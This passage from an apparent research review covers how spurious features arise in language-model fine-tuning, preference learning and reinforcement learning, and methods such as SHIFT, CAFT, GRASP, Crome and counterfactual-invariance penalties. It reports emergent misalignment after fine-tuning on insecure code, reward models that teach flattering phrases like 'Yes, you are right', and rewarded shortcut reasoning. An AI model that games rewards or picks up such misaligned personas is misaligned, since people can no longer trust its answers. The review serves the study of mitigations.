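| Same format as before | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Different currency sign | 0.627 | 0.856 |

The probe was better on familiar prompts and much worse after an irrelevant change. Methods based on transplanting did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks. This supports the idea that causal features are more robust, but the experiment tested ways to predict a model's errors, not ways to train a model to make fewer of them. The tasks also stayed the same when the prompts changed.

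Training better probes can make the reading itself more robust. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, argue that a direction can fail in a new environment either because it captures a spurious feature or because the model encodes the same concept differently there. Their method learns one direction shared by all environments, plus a correction for each environment that is orthogonal to the shared direction.

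One experiment tested probes that were trained to recognise harmful prompts from Gemma-2B's activations. In the training data, 95% of the harmful prompts used disguises such as role-play, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. When this relation was reversed, an ordinary probe was 46.5% accurate and one trained with invariant risk minimisation 47.5%, while the shared direction reached 81.5%. A simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, classified only 44% of the prompts correctly but still strongly affected whether the model refused.

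### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues tested a case in which the training data never separate the causal feature from the spurious one. In their training set of short biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could label every example correctly by learning gender instead of profession.

Their method, called SHIFT, brings in human judgement after training:

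1. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features.
2. An estimate of each feature's effect on the answer picks out those that the classifier uses.
3. A person looks at the texts that activate each of these features most and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
4. The method sets the irrelevant features to zero. The classifier can then train further on the original data.

The classifier, built on the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, used 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many had to do with gender, such as one that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

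| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the method used no examples in which gender and profession disagreed. Unlike rewriting the data, the method also didn't require anyone to identify gender as the problem in advance. However, it works only if a person can understand the features. When the researchers tried using individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them.

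Removing the features corrected most of the errors, which is strong evidence that those features had caused them. The experiment covered only one small model and one pair of professions, but others have since turned the procedure into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) runs this benchmark on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The edit also suits only this task, since another instruction might ask for the person's gender.

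### Removing a direction that nobody has named

SHIFT edits a model after it has learned the spurious feature. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes directions that represent an unwanted concept from the activations at every training step. This prevents fine-tuning from building on them, but someone still has to identify the concept.

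Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to avoid this step. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They attribute this to a confounder. The dataset's designer asked for code by someone hiding malicious intent, so every example contains both the task and a malicious persona. In an earlier experiment, fine-tuning on the same insecure code with an educational purpose did not cause the problem, which suggests the persona matters more than the code.

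Their method, GRASP, looks for the persona in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. Each training example pushes a weight matrix in some direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the push has a spurious part and a task part:

- The spurious part always points in the same direction and differs only in strength between examples.
- The task part spreads over many directions, because a complex task involves many different skills.
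- The spurious part is much larger, because the pretrained model did not expect this persona to go with this task.

When training adds up thousands of pushes, the persona's contributions accumulate in one direction while the task's contributions spread out. The largest component of the total change should then be the persona. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components in order of size, finds it. Each component is a pair of directions, u for what the matrix writes and v for what it reads. If u₁ and v₁ are the pair it finds, and u_S and v_S the true pair, then

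|u₁·u_S| × |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2M / (α√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows).

Here α is the average strength of the spurious part, M is the size of the average task part, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. A perfect match gives 1. If the task part is a fifth as large as the spurious part and spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 1 − 0.4/5 = 0.92 in a large dataset. With 100 directions, it is at least 0.96.

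The algorithm fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is an ordinary one, and its only purpose is to find u and v for each weight matrix. The second run starts again from the pretrained model and, at every step, subtracts from the gradient g its component along that pair:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ · uvᵀ.

Unlike CAFT, this method does not edit the activations. The model keeps whatever it already represented in that direction but stops adding to it. That matters when the pretrained model needs the same feature for legitimate purposes.

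The first test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The table shows how often its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and how often it wrote vulnerable code on coding tasks. The dataset taught the model to write vulnerable code, so a high figure in the last column counts as success.

| Method | Labels for the direction | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
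| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, one pass | Yes | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, two passes | Yes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | No | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP found a direction whose removal eliminated the misaligned answers and left most of the coding behaviour intact. Probing alone involves no such intervention. If the largest component had represented the coding task, blocking it should have ruined the code. GRASP's advantage over CAFT is less certain, because the better CAFT variant had already reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%, and GRASP needed a third pass over the data to clearly outperform it on the coding task.

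Results on smaller models were more mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to about 20 of 800 general questions (2.5%), and GRASP reduced this to about five (0.6%). Removing the same direction from the activations during training reduced the rate only to 1.1%, but that model followed the style of the medical data more closely, scoring 2.85 out of 5 compared with 2.28 for GRASP.

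The third dataset consisted of financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it with a right-wing slant. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's rate of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 0.397. The quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

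These experiments include tasks outside the fine-tuning data, but they measure whether an unwanted trait spreads to those tasks, not whether the model improves at them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also chose datasets for which their assumptions seemed plausible. Sentiment classification might not meet those assumptions, because the difference between praise and criticism could be the largest component.

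Instruction tuning raises a similar problem. Kung and Peng's model learned from a single example per task to give only permitted answers. A habit like this, which every example teaches, could also dominate the change in the weights, and GRASP would then block it even though it is useful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the components GRASP finds and using domain knowledge to decide which to remove, but the method was meant to avoid relying on human judgement.

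## What preference and reinforcement learning make a model depend on

After instruction tuning, most developers train the model further on judgements of answers, which may come from people, another model or a program that checks the result. This stage can also teach a spurious feature. If longer answers tend to win comparisons, the model can learn to write at length, much as it could learn to rely on the food mentioned in the pizza lovers' reviews.

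### How comparisons teach a spurious feature

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the model's earlier probabilities as the reference point. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified version in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Let Δc be the difference in content between the preferred and the rejected answer, and Δs the difference in style. The loss for the pair is

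−log σ( β · (a·Δc + b·Δs) ),

where σ turns any number into a probability, a and b are the weights that training adjusts, and β is a constant. Any increase in the sum lowers the loss, whether it comes from content or style.

One of the two ways style can gain weight is mean bias, where preferred answers are, for example, longer on average. If both weights start at zero, the first training step changes the style weight b in proportion to the average of Δs, so the model favours longer answers from that step on.

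The other is leakage, where the difference in style is related to the difference in content. In the following example, preferred answers are no longer or shorter on average than rejected ones, and a and β are both 1:

| Share of pairs | Content difference | Length difference | Score difference if b = 0 | Score difference if b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Half | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

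The average loss is 0.18 if the model ignores length and 0.13 if it favours short answers. Favouring short answers makes the model more confident in close comparisons and less confident in easy ones, and the first change affects the loss more. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that cancelling the average difference in style does not remove leakage.

More comparisons from the same source don't help, because both effects depend on how the data arose, not how much there is. It does help to add ties, which are pairs of answers with the same content but different styles, where each answer counts as preferred half the time. If m is the difference between their scores, the loss is −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], which is lowest when m is zero, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest score differences, which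 reduces reliance on style about as much as a larger number of randomly selected ties. Making ties, however, requires knowing which features are only style.

If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, training can reward whatever distinguishes the two models' answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares such data with answers from a pool of models ranked by a judge. Reward accuracy during training differed by about 27% between the two datasets. The paper attributes the difference to signals specific to the models that wrote the answers.

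### Supervised and preference training with planted cues

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three training methods on data with planted cues, using Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer. DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers, each labelled good or bad.

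They planted two kinds of cue. In "feature ambiguity", preferred answers contain something irrelevant that rejected answers lack, such as a date. In "distributional narrowness", preferred answers come from a small part of the normal range. For example, the answers to all the affected mathematics problems lie between 1 and 5. Each cue affected either 10% or 90% of the training pairs. The table gives average accuracy over the three models with the cue at 10% and then at 90%:

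| Task and cue | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, certain common words | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5%, 32.9% | 40.1%, 37.1% | 38.4%, 39.9% |
| Documents, a date in the answer | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
| Documents, answer late in the text | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
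| Documents, always "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |

In mathematics, DPO and KTO were far more accurate than supervised training, but adding more of the cue seldom hurt any method much. One reason may be that the planted words were common ones, such as "the" and "in", which most solutions contain anyway. On the instruction tasks with the three-word vocabulary, the methods differed little. Two other instruction tasks are almost uninformative because most of the models scored close to zero.

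In Shuieh and colleagues' results, supervised training usually had the highest accuracy on questions about documents. But it lost 36 points when the preferred answer was always "no answer", compared with 2.5 for DPO. These figures seem to conflict with their conclusion that preference methods can be more vulnerable to surface cues on this task.

DPO may have seemed steady only because it changed the models very little. Models trained with it were about 30% accurate on document questions, whatever the cue. The supervised runs also used a learning rate almost seven times as high as DPO's and made three passes over the data instead of one. The results do not include the models' accuracy before this training, so they do not show how much each method changed it. Each model was tested on the task it was trained on, so the study does not measure performance on unseen tasks.

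### Reward models that should ignore style

Developers can also use comparisons indirectly, by training a reward model to score answers and then training the language model to get high scores. If the reward model scores some bad answers too highly, the language model can learn to produce them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how a reward model can be accurate on its training data but fail in new situations because it has learned the wrong causes of people's preferences.

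Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply counterfactual invariance to the reward model. They name a spurious factor, such as length, and sort the answers into groups by its value. To the usual loss they add

λ · Σ MMD(rewards in group m, rewards in group m′),

where the sum covers all pairs of groups. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ, so the penalty pushes short and long answers towards the same spread of rewards. The unconditional version compares all the answers, while the conditional version treats preferred and rejected answers separately.

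One test used questions in which the user suggests the right answer but is unsure of it. The phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers to 92.67% of the test questions. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

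Veitch and colleagues' theory predicts that the conditional version should do better here. The researchers placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label caused that part of the text. But the user was always right, so the test measures a verbal habit, not whether the model agrees with mistakes.

Another test closely resembles the pizza example. Wang and colleagues altered review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food on Yelp. A bias above zero means that the model leans towards "positive" when a review mentions the topic:

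| Reviews that mention | Measure | Ordinary reward model | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Yelp) | Accuracy | 67.48% | 99.09% | 97.57% |
| Food (Yelp) | Bias | 7.31 | 0.71 | −0.86 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | Accuracy | 75.78% | 56.35% | 89.45% |
| Comedy (IMDB) | Bias | 20.09 | 7.99 | 12.41 |

On Yelp, both versions nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy from 67%, a surprisingly low starting point for judging whether a review is positive. On IMDB, the conditional version reduced the bias most but brought accuracy close to guessing, which itself leaves little bias to measure. The researchers also report less discrimination between demographic groups and a better balance between quality and length. None of the experiments tests ability on an unseen task.

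*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that does not require anyone to name the spurious factors. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model learns what to respond to by comparing the original and rewritten answers. To teach it what to ignore, Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answers that question. The loss for these ties has the same form as Moya and colleagues' tie loss.

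The main test was RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the reward model has to pick the better one. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two answers directly:

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90% | 97.12% | 97.54% |
| Hard chat | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% |
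| Safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% |
| Reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% |
| Average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Crome's average lead over RRM was only 1.1 points. The lead also fell, from 5.3 to 2.6 points, when the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote the extra pairs instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote them for the results above. Some of the gain may therefore come from what the stronger model has learned about good answers.

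Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 types of altered input, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. However, altering the inputs reduced Crome's accuracy by nearly as much as RRM's (19.78% compared with 21.54%), so most of its advantage on altered inputs reflects higher accuracy in general.

Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of several answers by another model. When the reward models picked from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.79% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.88%, with the rest tied. The researchers did not train a language model with Crome's rewards, so the experiment does not show whether doing so would improve zero-shot generalisation.

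*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the relevant signal in another way, by checking how well a model can recover the prompt's intention from the answer. Adding this check improved a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%.

### Comparing answers to two versions of a prompt

A language model can also respond to an irrelevant feature of the prompt, such as the user's race or gender. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't discourage this. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives answer i the training signal

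(r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where r_i is the answer's reward. If a man and a woman ask the same question, their prompts form separate groups, and no part of the signal compares one group with the other.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a widely used reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black one, or a man instead of a woman. GRPO removes this difference by subtracting the mean score of the answers sampled for each prompt. But answers also scored higher, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, when paired with the version of the prompt they were written for. GRPO does not remove this bonus, so it rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to the race or gender mentioned.

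The researchers tested four ways of connecting the two versions:

- *Response matching* penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts.
- *Reward symmetrisation* scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with two scores of 5.
- *Reward expectation matching* penalises the gap between the average rewards for the two prompts, although the reward model may not use the same scale for both.
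- *Transformed reward expectation matching* avoids the problem of scale by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt.

For the last of these, let x and x′ be prompts that mention a woman and a man, and y and y′ the model's answers to them. A simple program, τ, swaps words such as "she" and "he". The loss is

½ ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²,

where E is an average over sampled answers. Both rewards in each bracket use the same prompt, so anything the reward model adds to every answer under that prompt cancels. Suppose the answers written for the woman average 5.0 under her prompt, and the reworded answers written for the man average 4.4. The first half of the loss is then ½ × 0.6² = 0.18.

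To train and test the model, the researchers used language models to build 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, meaning both versions should get the same advice. They labelled another 379 dependent, meaning the answer should change, as with requests for notable female or male filmmakers. For the other 466, the answer can change or stay the same.

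They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts that mention no people, then trained it on the invariant pairs. Ordinary GRPO improved the answers' general quality but widened the gaps between groups. It produced the largest difference in yes-or-no decisions about people. Language-model judges also gave it the lowest scores for equal substance, tone and assumed ability. The four alternatives achieved similar general quality with smaller gaps. The judges gave the transformed method the best scores, but no method restored the invariance the model had before reinforcement learning.

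Response matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a female change-management executive, one model trained this way described the job as centered on gender inclusion, which it did not do for a male executive. The two answers began alike and then diverged, so small differences in next-word probabilities can add up over a long answer. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, which makes single ratings unreliable, but the comparisons average over many ratings.

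A model that ignored gender everywhere would fail on the filmmakers example. Demir and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with dependent pairs in the training data, applying the new objectives only to the invariant pairs. On held-out dependent prompts, the judges' scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level with reward symmetrisation and the transformed method, so these models still used demographic information where it mattered. However, the transformed method gave fewer right answers to multiple-choice questions where different treatment was correct, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as under ordinary GRPO. These tests cover held-out prompts and bias benchmarks, and do not measure the model's ability on new types of task.

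### Rewards for a right answer

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so training doesn't need a reward model. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, avoids a reward model's biases, but a shortcut that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested what a model's answers depend on by intervening on parts of the process. They replaced the written reasoning steps with random ones, or added a wrong hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect answer. For models with a separate thinking stage, they also replaced the thinking. A significant loss of accuracy counts as a causal effect on the answer:

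| | Wrong hint has an effect | Wrong hint has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps have an effect | Mixture | Ideal: the answer follows from the reasoning |
| Random steps have no effect | The reasoning only justifies the answer | The answer may come from memory |

On multiplication problems, random reasoning steps reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, while a wrong hint reduced it only to 98.2%. Its answers there depended much more on the reasoning steps than on the hint, which is the ideal structure.

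Fu and colleagues measured reliance on spurious features as the share of accuracy a model loses when irrelevant facts, such as "a = 7 and b = −5", are added to problems from the MATH500 benchmark. They trained two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one instruction-tuned and one base, with GRPO on mathematics problems. For the instruction-tuned model, the number of datasets with an ideal structure rose from one to four out of six, and reliance fell from 39% to about 17%. For the base model, the number went from zero to one, back to zero and then to two, and reliance moved in the opposite direction each time.

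Across the checkpoints of both runs, the changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.065). That p-value matches a calculation with eight points, which would include the two starting points, where both changes are zero by definition. The other points are not independent, because they come from only two runs.

More training could improve both measures, so even a stronger correlation would not show that one affects the other. In the second run the two measures rise and fall together, which is some evidence against a simple trend, but the dip comes from a single dataset changing category. A better test would be to reduce reliance directly, for instance by training on problems with irrelevant facts, and see whether the structure changes.

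The count of ideal structures also hides some changes for the worse. The table shows the share of accuracy lost to a wrong hint in the run that started from the instruction-tuned model:

| Dataset | Before | After | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 13.1% | 0% | Became ideal |
| Addition | 7.2% | 20.4% | Not ideal |
| Multiplication | 6.3% | 9.0% | Not ideal |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 11.2% | 1.5% | Became ideal |
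| FOLIO (logic) | 3.8% | 0% | Ideal throughout |
| LogiQA (logic) | 3.1% | 1.9% | Became ideal |

The result on LogiQA was classified as ideal because a small effect was no longer statistically significant, while the model became more sensitive to hints on addition and multiplication problems.

Fu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing two training methods on the same data. They trained one copy of the base model with GRPO and another by distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled model did better than the GRPO model on the original MATH500 problems but worse on those with irrelevant facts added. This suggests that training with a reward made the model depend less on irrelevant features than imitation did, at least in mathematics.

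The GRPO runs used only mathematics problems, so the three logic datasets are the closest any of these studies comes to testing unseen tasks, though instruction tuning may already have included logic questions. The instruction-tuned model had an ideal structure on one of the three before GRPO and on all three after it. But this measures how the model reaches its answers, not how many are correct. Average accuracy over all six datasets, including the mathematics ones, rose only from 59% to 62%.

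## Other explanations for the gains, and what a fair test requires

When a causal training method raises a model's score on unseen tasks, the gain may come from more varied training data, abilities learned in pretraining, ordinary regularisation or greater model size rather than from the causal part of the method. Most experiments with causal methods do not rule out these other explanations.

### More varied training tasks

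The cleanest evidence on variety comes from a toy task. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each instruction is a rule, such as "replace the first *aa* with *bac*", which turns *caaba* into *cbacba*. They kept the training set at a million examples and varied the number of rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in the training set.

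Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even with thousands of examples per rule. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always generalised.

The kind of rule also mattered. In another experiment, the training rules covered only strings with a strict pattern: repeated letters (*aaabbbccc*), repeated blocks (*abcabc*) or mirrored blocks (*abccbaabc*). Models trained on one pattern scored zero on less regular strings, and combining the first two patterns did not help. Models trained on all three generalised if they had seen more than 500 rules.

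Pretrained models also benefit from variety. A follow-up, *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), trained Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), inside longer expressions. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules improved accuracy on unseen ones. But every test rule was still a rewriting rule, so these experiments show transfer to new instructions within one type of task. The threshold of 400 rules doesn't indicate how many types of task an instruction-tuning collection needs.

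Newer work also finds that more varied training data helps models generalise, though the size of the gain varies. *DIVE* (2026) trained models to use software tools. Increasing the data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples of one kind did not close the generalisation gap left by a lack of variety, and at the larger sizes it could widen that gap on most unfamiliar benchmarks. *Forge* (2026) calls a similar result striking, but training on ten optimisation tasks instead of three raised the average score on other benchmarks only from 53.0 to 53.6.

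The variety of training tasks can matter more than their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents simple linear tasks as directions on a sphere and draws the training tasks from a cap around one pole. The models could do tasks near the opposite pole only when the cap extended about 120° from its centre. The models had to infer each task from examples in the prompt, so this was not zero-shot generalisation.

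A defender of the causal account can reply that variety itself helps a model learn causal features. A model with few rewriting rules to learn can memorise that *aa* becomes *bac* and ignore the replacement given in the instruction. Memorising is harder with more rules. Similarly, in strings patterned like *aaabbbccc*, the second letter always matches the first, so the model need not read both. Adding mirrored strings breaks this correlation. Zhang and colleagues did not test which letters their models used, so this explanation remains a guess.

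Adding tasks does not break every correlation. Suppose a developer adds a hundred other tasks to the pizza lovers' sentiment data. Among the examples with the sentiment instruction, 90% of the pizza reviews are still positive, and only more sentiment data can change that. The other tasks may teach the model to represent food separately from opinion, which would help with a new question about food, but they don't train it to stop using food to judge sentiment.

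Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found correlations like this in the data for Tülu 3, an open model tuned on about 940,000 examples from many datasets. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes responds to formal vocabulary with unrequested code. The model had also learned to reject true claims about inventions. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not. About 250 training examples had used the same question format for false claims, such as James Watt inventing the airplane.

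Adding examples with true claims in that format reduced the error, and the retrained models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Variety worked here because the question's format no longer predicted the answer. This makes it more a way to achieve causal learning than an alternative to it, much like the edited reviews that paired each food with both opinions.

### Abilities from pretraining

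According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning mostly teaches it which format to use. This view fits Kung and Peng's finding that one example per task was enough to teach the permitted answers.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested how little tuning a model needs. They trained two base models on 1,030 responses without the instructions that went with them. They also trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems. The table shows how often a language model acting as judge preferred each model's answers to those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version, where 50% means equal quality:

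| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could answer a factual question in ordinary prose. Hewitt and colleagues even got a win rate of 24.4% from Llama-2-7B without further training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made an answer more likely to end as it got longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

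The base models could already match responses to instructions. Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. But the base model did not tend to produce responses at all. Any method that teaches a model to answer in a suitable form could therefore improve its scores on unseen tasks, even if it does not change which features the model relies on.

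Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, asked whether tuning adds knowledge. They took multiple-choice questions from medicine, history, engineering and law, and used prompts with examples to find out what each base model would answer. They then built three training sets of equal size:

- questions that the base model answered correctly, with the right answers;
- questions that it got wrong, with the right answers;
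- the same questions that it got wrong, with its own wrong answers.

These are the results for Mistral-7B after training on history questions:

| Test questions | Already right | Wrong, then corrected | Wrong, left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, same source | 46.80% | 33.20% | 40.80% |
| History, from MMLU | 67.74% | 29.35% | 50.11% |
| Other subjects, from MMLU | 53.07% | 32.98% | 45.07% |

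Ren and colleagues found that training a model on wrong answers that agreed with its beliefs worked better than training it on right answers that contradicted them. Averaged over four models and four subjects, the advantage was 5.25 points on questions from the same source, 9.78 on other questions in the same subject and 6.97 on other subjects. The result reversed in three of the 48 comparisons. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly helps a model express what it already knows.

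A spurious feature could also explain this result. For the corrected set, the researchers selected only questions where the base model's preferred answer was wrong. A model can therefore lower its training loss by learning to avoid the answer it would otherwise choose. On new questions its first choice is often right, so avoiding it hurts accuracy. A model whose first choice is right 55% of the time could score at most 45% if it always avoided that choice. Testing whether the tuned models avoid the answers they preferred before tuning more often than their accuracy requires would help separate the two explanations. All the tests were also multiple-choice, so they cover new domains but not new types of task.

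Pretraining doesn't seem to account for all the gains. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated out the simple changes that tuning makes and added them to a base model. These changes were enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but a gap remained on school mathematics and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that critics of the hypothesis have found many tasks on which substantial further training keeps improving performance, but also that critics and supporters have used vague terms such as "knowledge" differently.

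Even if an ability comes from pretraining, tuning can affect when the model uses it. Hewitt and colleagues' mathematics-trained model answered in the style of its training data when a question resembled that data, and answered most other questions normally. Similarly, a base model may be able to judge sentiment from either the opinion words or the food, and tuning on the pizza lovers' reviews may make it more likely to use the food. The pretraining account explains why the model has both abilities, but not which one it will use.

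### Regularisation without a causal graph

Like Chen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues attribute poor performance on unseen tasks to spurious correlations, but their two-part method, task knowledge injection, has no causal model.

The first part creates 192 "latent tasks", each consisting of a random vector and a small trainable change to the model's weights. For each training example, the method finds the two latent tasks in the example's group whose vectors are most similar to the input. It combines their weight changes and trains them together with the model. Similar inputs therefore share some of these weight changes, even if they come from different tasks.

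The second part searches for an altered version of each input that makes the earlier model more likely to produce the target. The search adjusts the numbers that represent the words and penalises large departures from the original. The model then trains on both versions, with an extra loss term for whichever version it handles worse.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 700 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested on 119 tasks of other types. They also tested on FLAN, a separate collection whose task types may overlap with the training data. PACE and IACA are two existing methods that train for consistency, and IACA also adds variations of the instructions. The scores are Rouge-L:

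| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, FLAN | Vicuna-13B, new tasks | Vicuna-13B, FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 47.96 | 49.09 | 46.80 | 48.75 |
| PACE | 47.39 | 49.14 | 46.70 | 46.65 |
| IACA | 48.67 | 48.44 | 44.65 | 45.52 |
| Task knowledge injection | 50.04 | 50.61 | 47.96 | 49.76 |

The new method scored 1.0 to 2.1 points higher than ordinary tuning. These gains are small, but the method was tested on a broader range of new tasks than structural instruction tuning was, and the ordinary tuning baseline is itself far better than the untuned models. The random vectors don't represent known causal factors, so a method can apparently improve performance on new tasks by sharing weights between similar inputs, without learning what causes the answers.

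The method might still reduce reliance on spurious features. Training on the harder of two versions of an input resembles the invariance methods, which also train a model to give the same answer after an irrelevant change. But Zhao and colleagues measured only the quality of the answers, not which cues the models used. IACA also did worse than ordinary tuning in three of the four columns, which is evidence against a simple link between consistency and generalisation. Weight averaging matched or beat causal fine-tuning on most of the planted cues, and this is another reason to compare causal methods with plain regularisation.

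### Larger models

Larger models usually perform better on unseen tasks, but the effect of size on their sensitivity to spurious features depends on the kind of feature. *FLUKE* (2025) edited school mathematics problems and measured how often the edits disrupted three Llama 3.1 models. For spelling changes, the rate fell from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 2% at 70 billion and stayed at 2% at 405 billion. For edits involving negation, the rates were 22%, 17% and 18%. Yang and colleagues also found that the gains from size eventually stopped in their tests of Qwen2.5.

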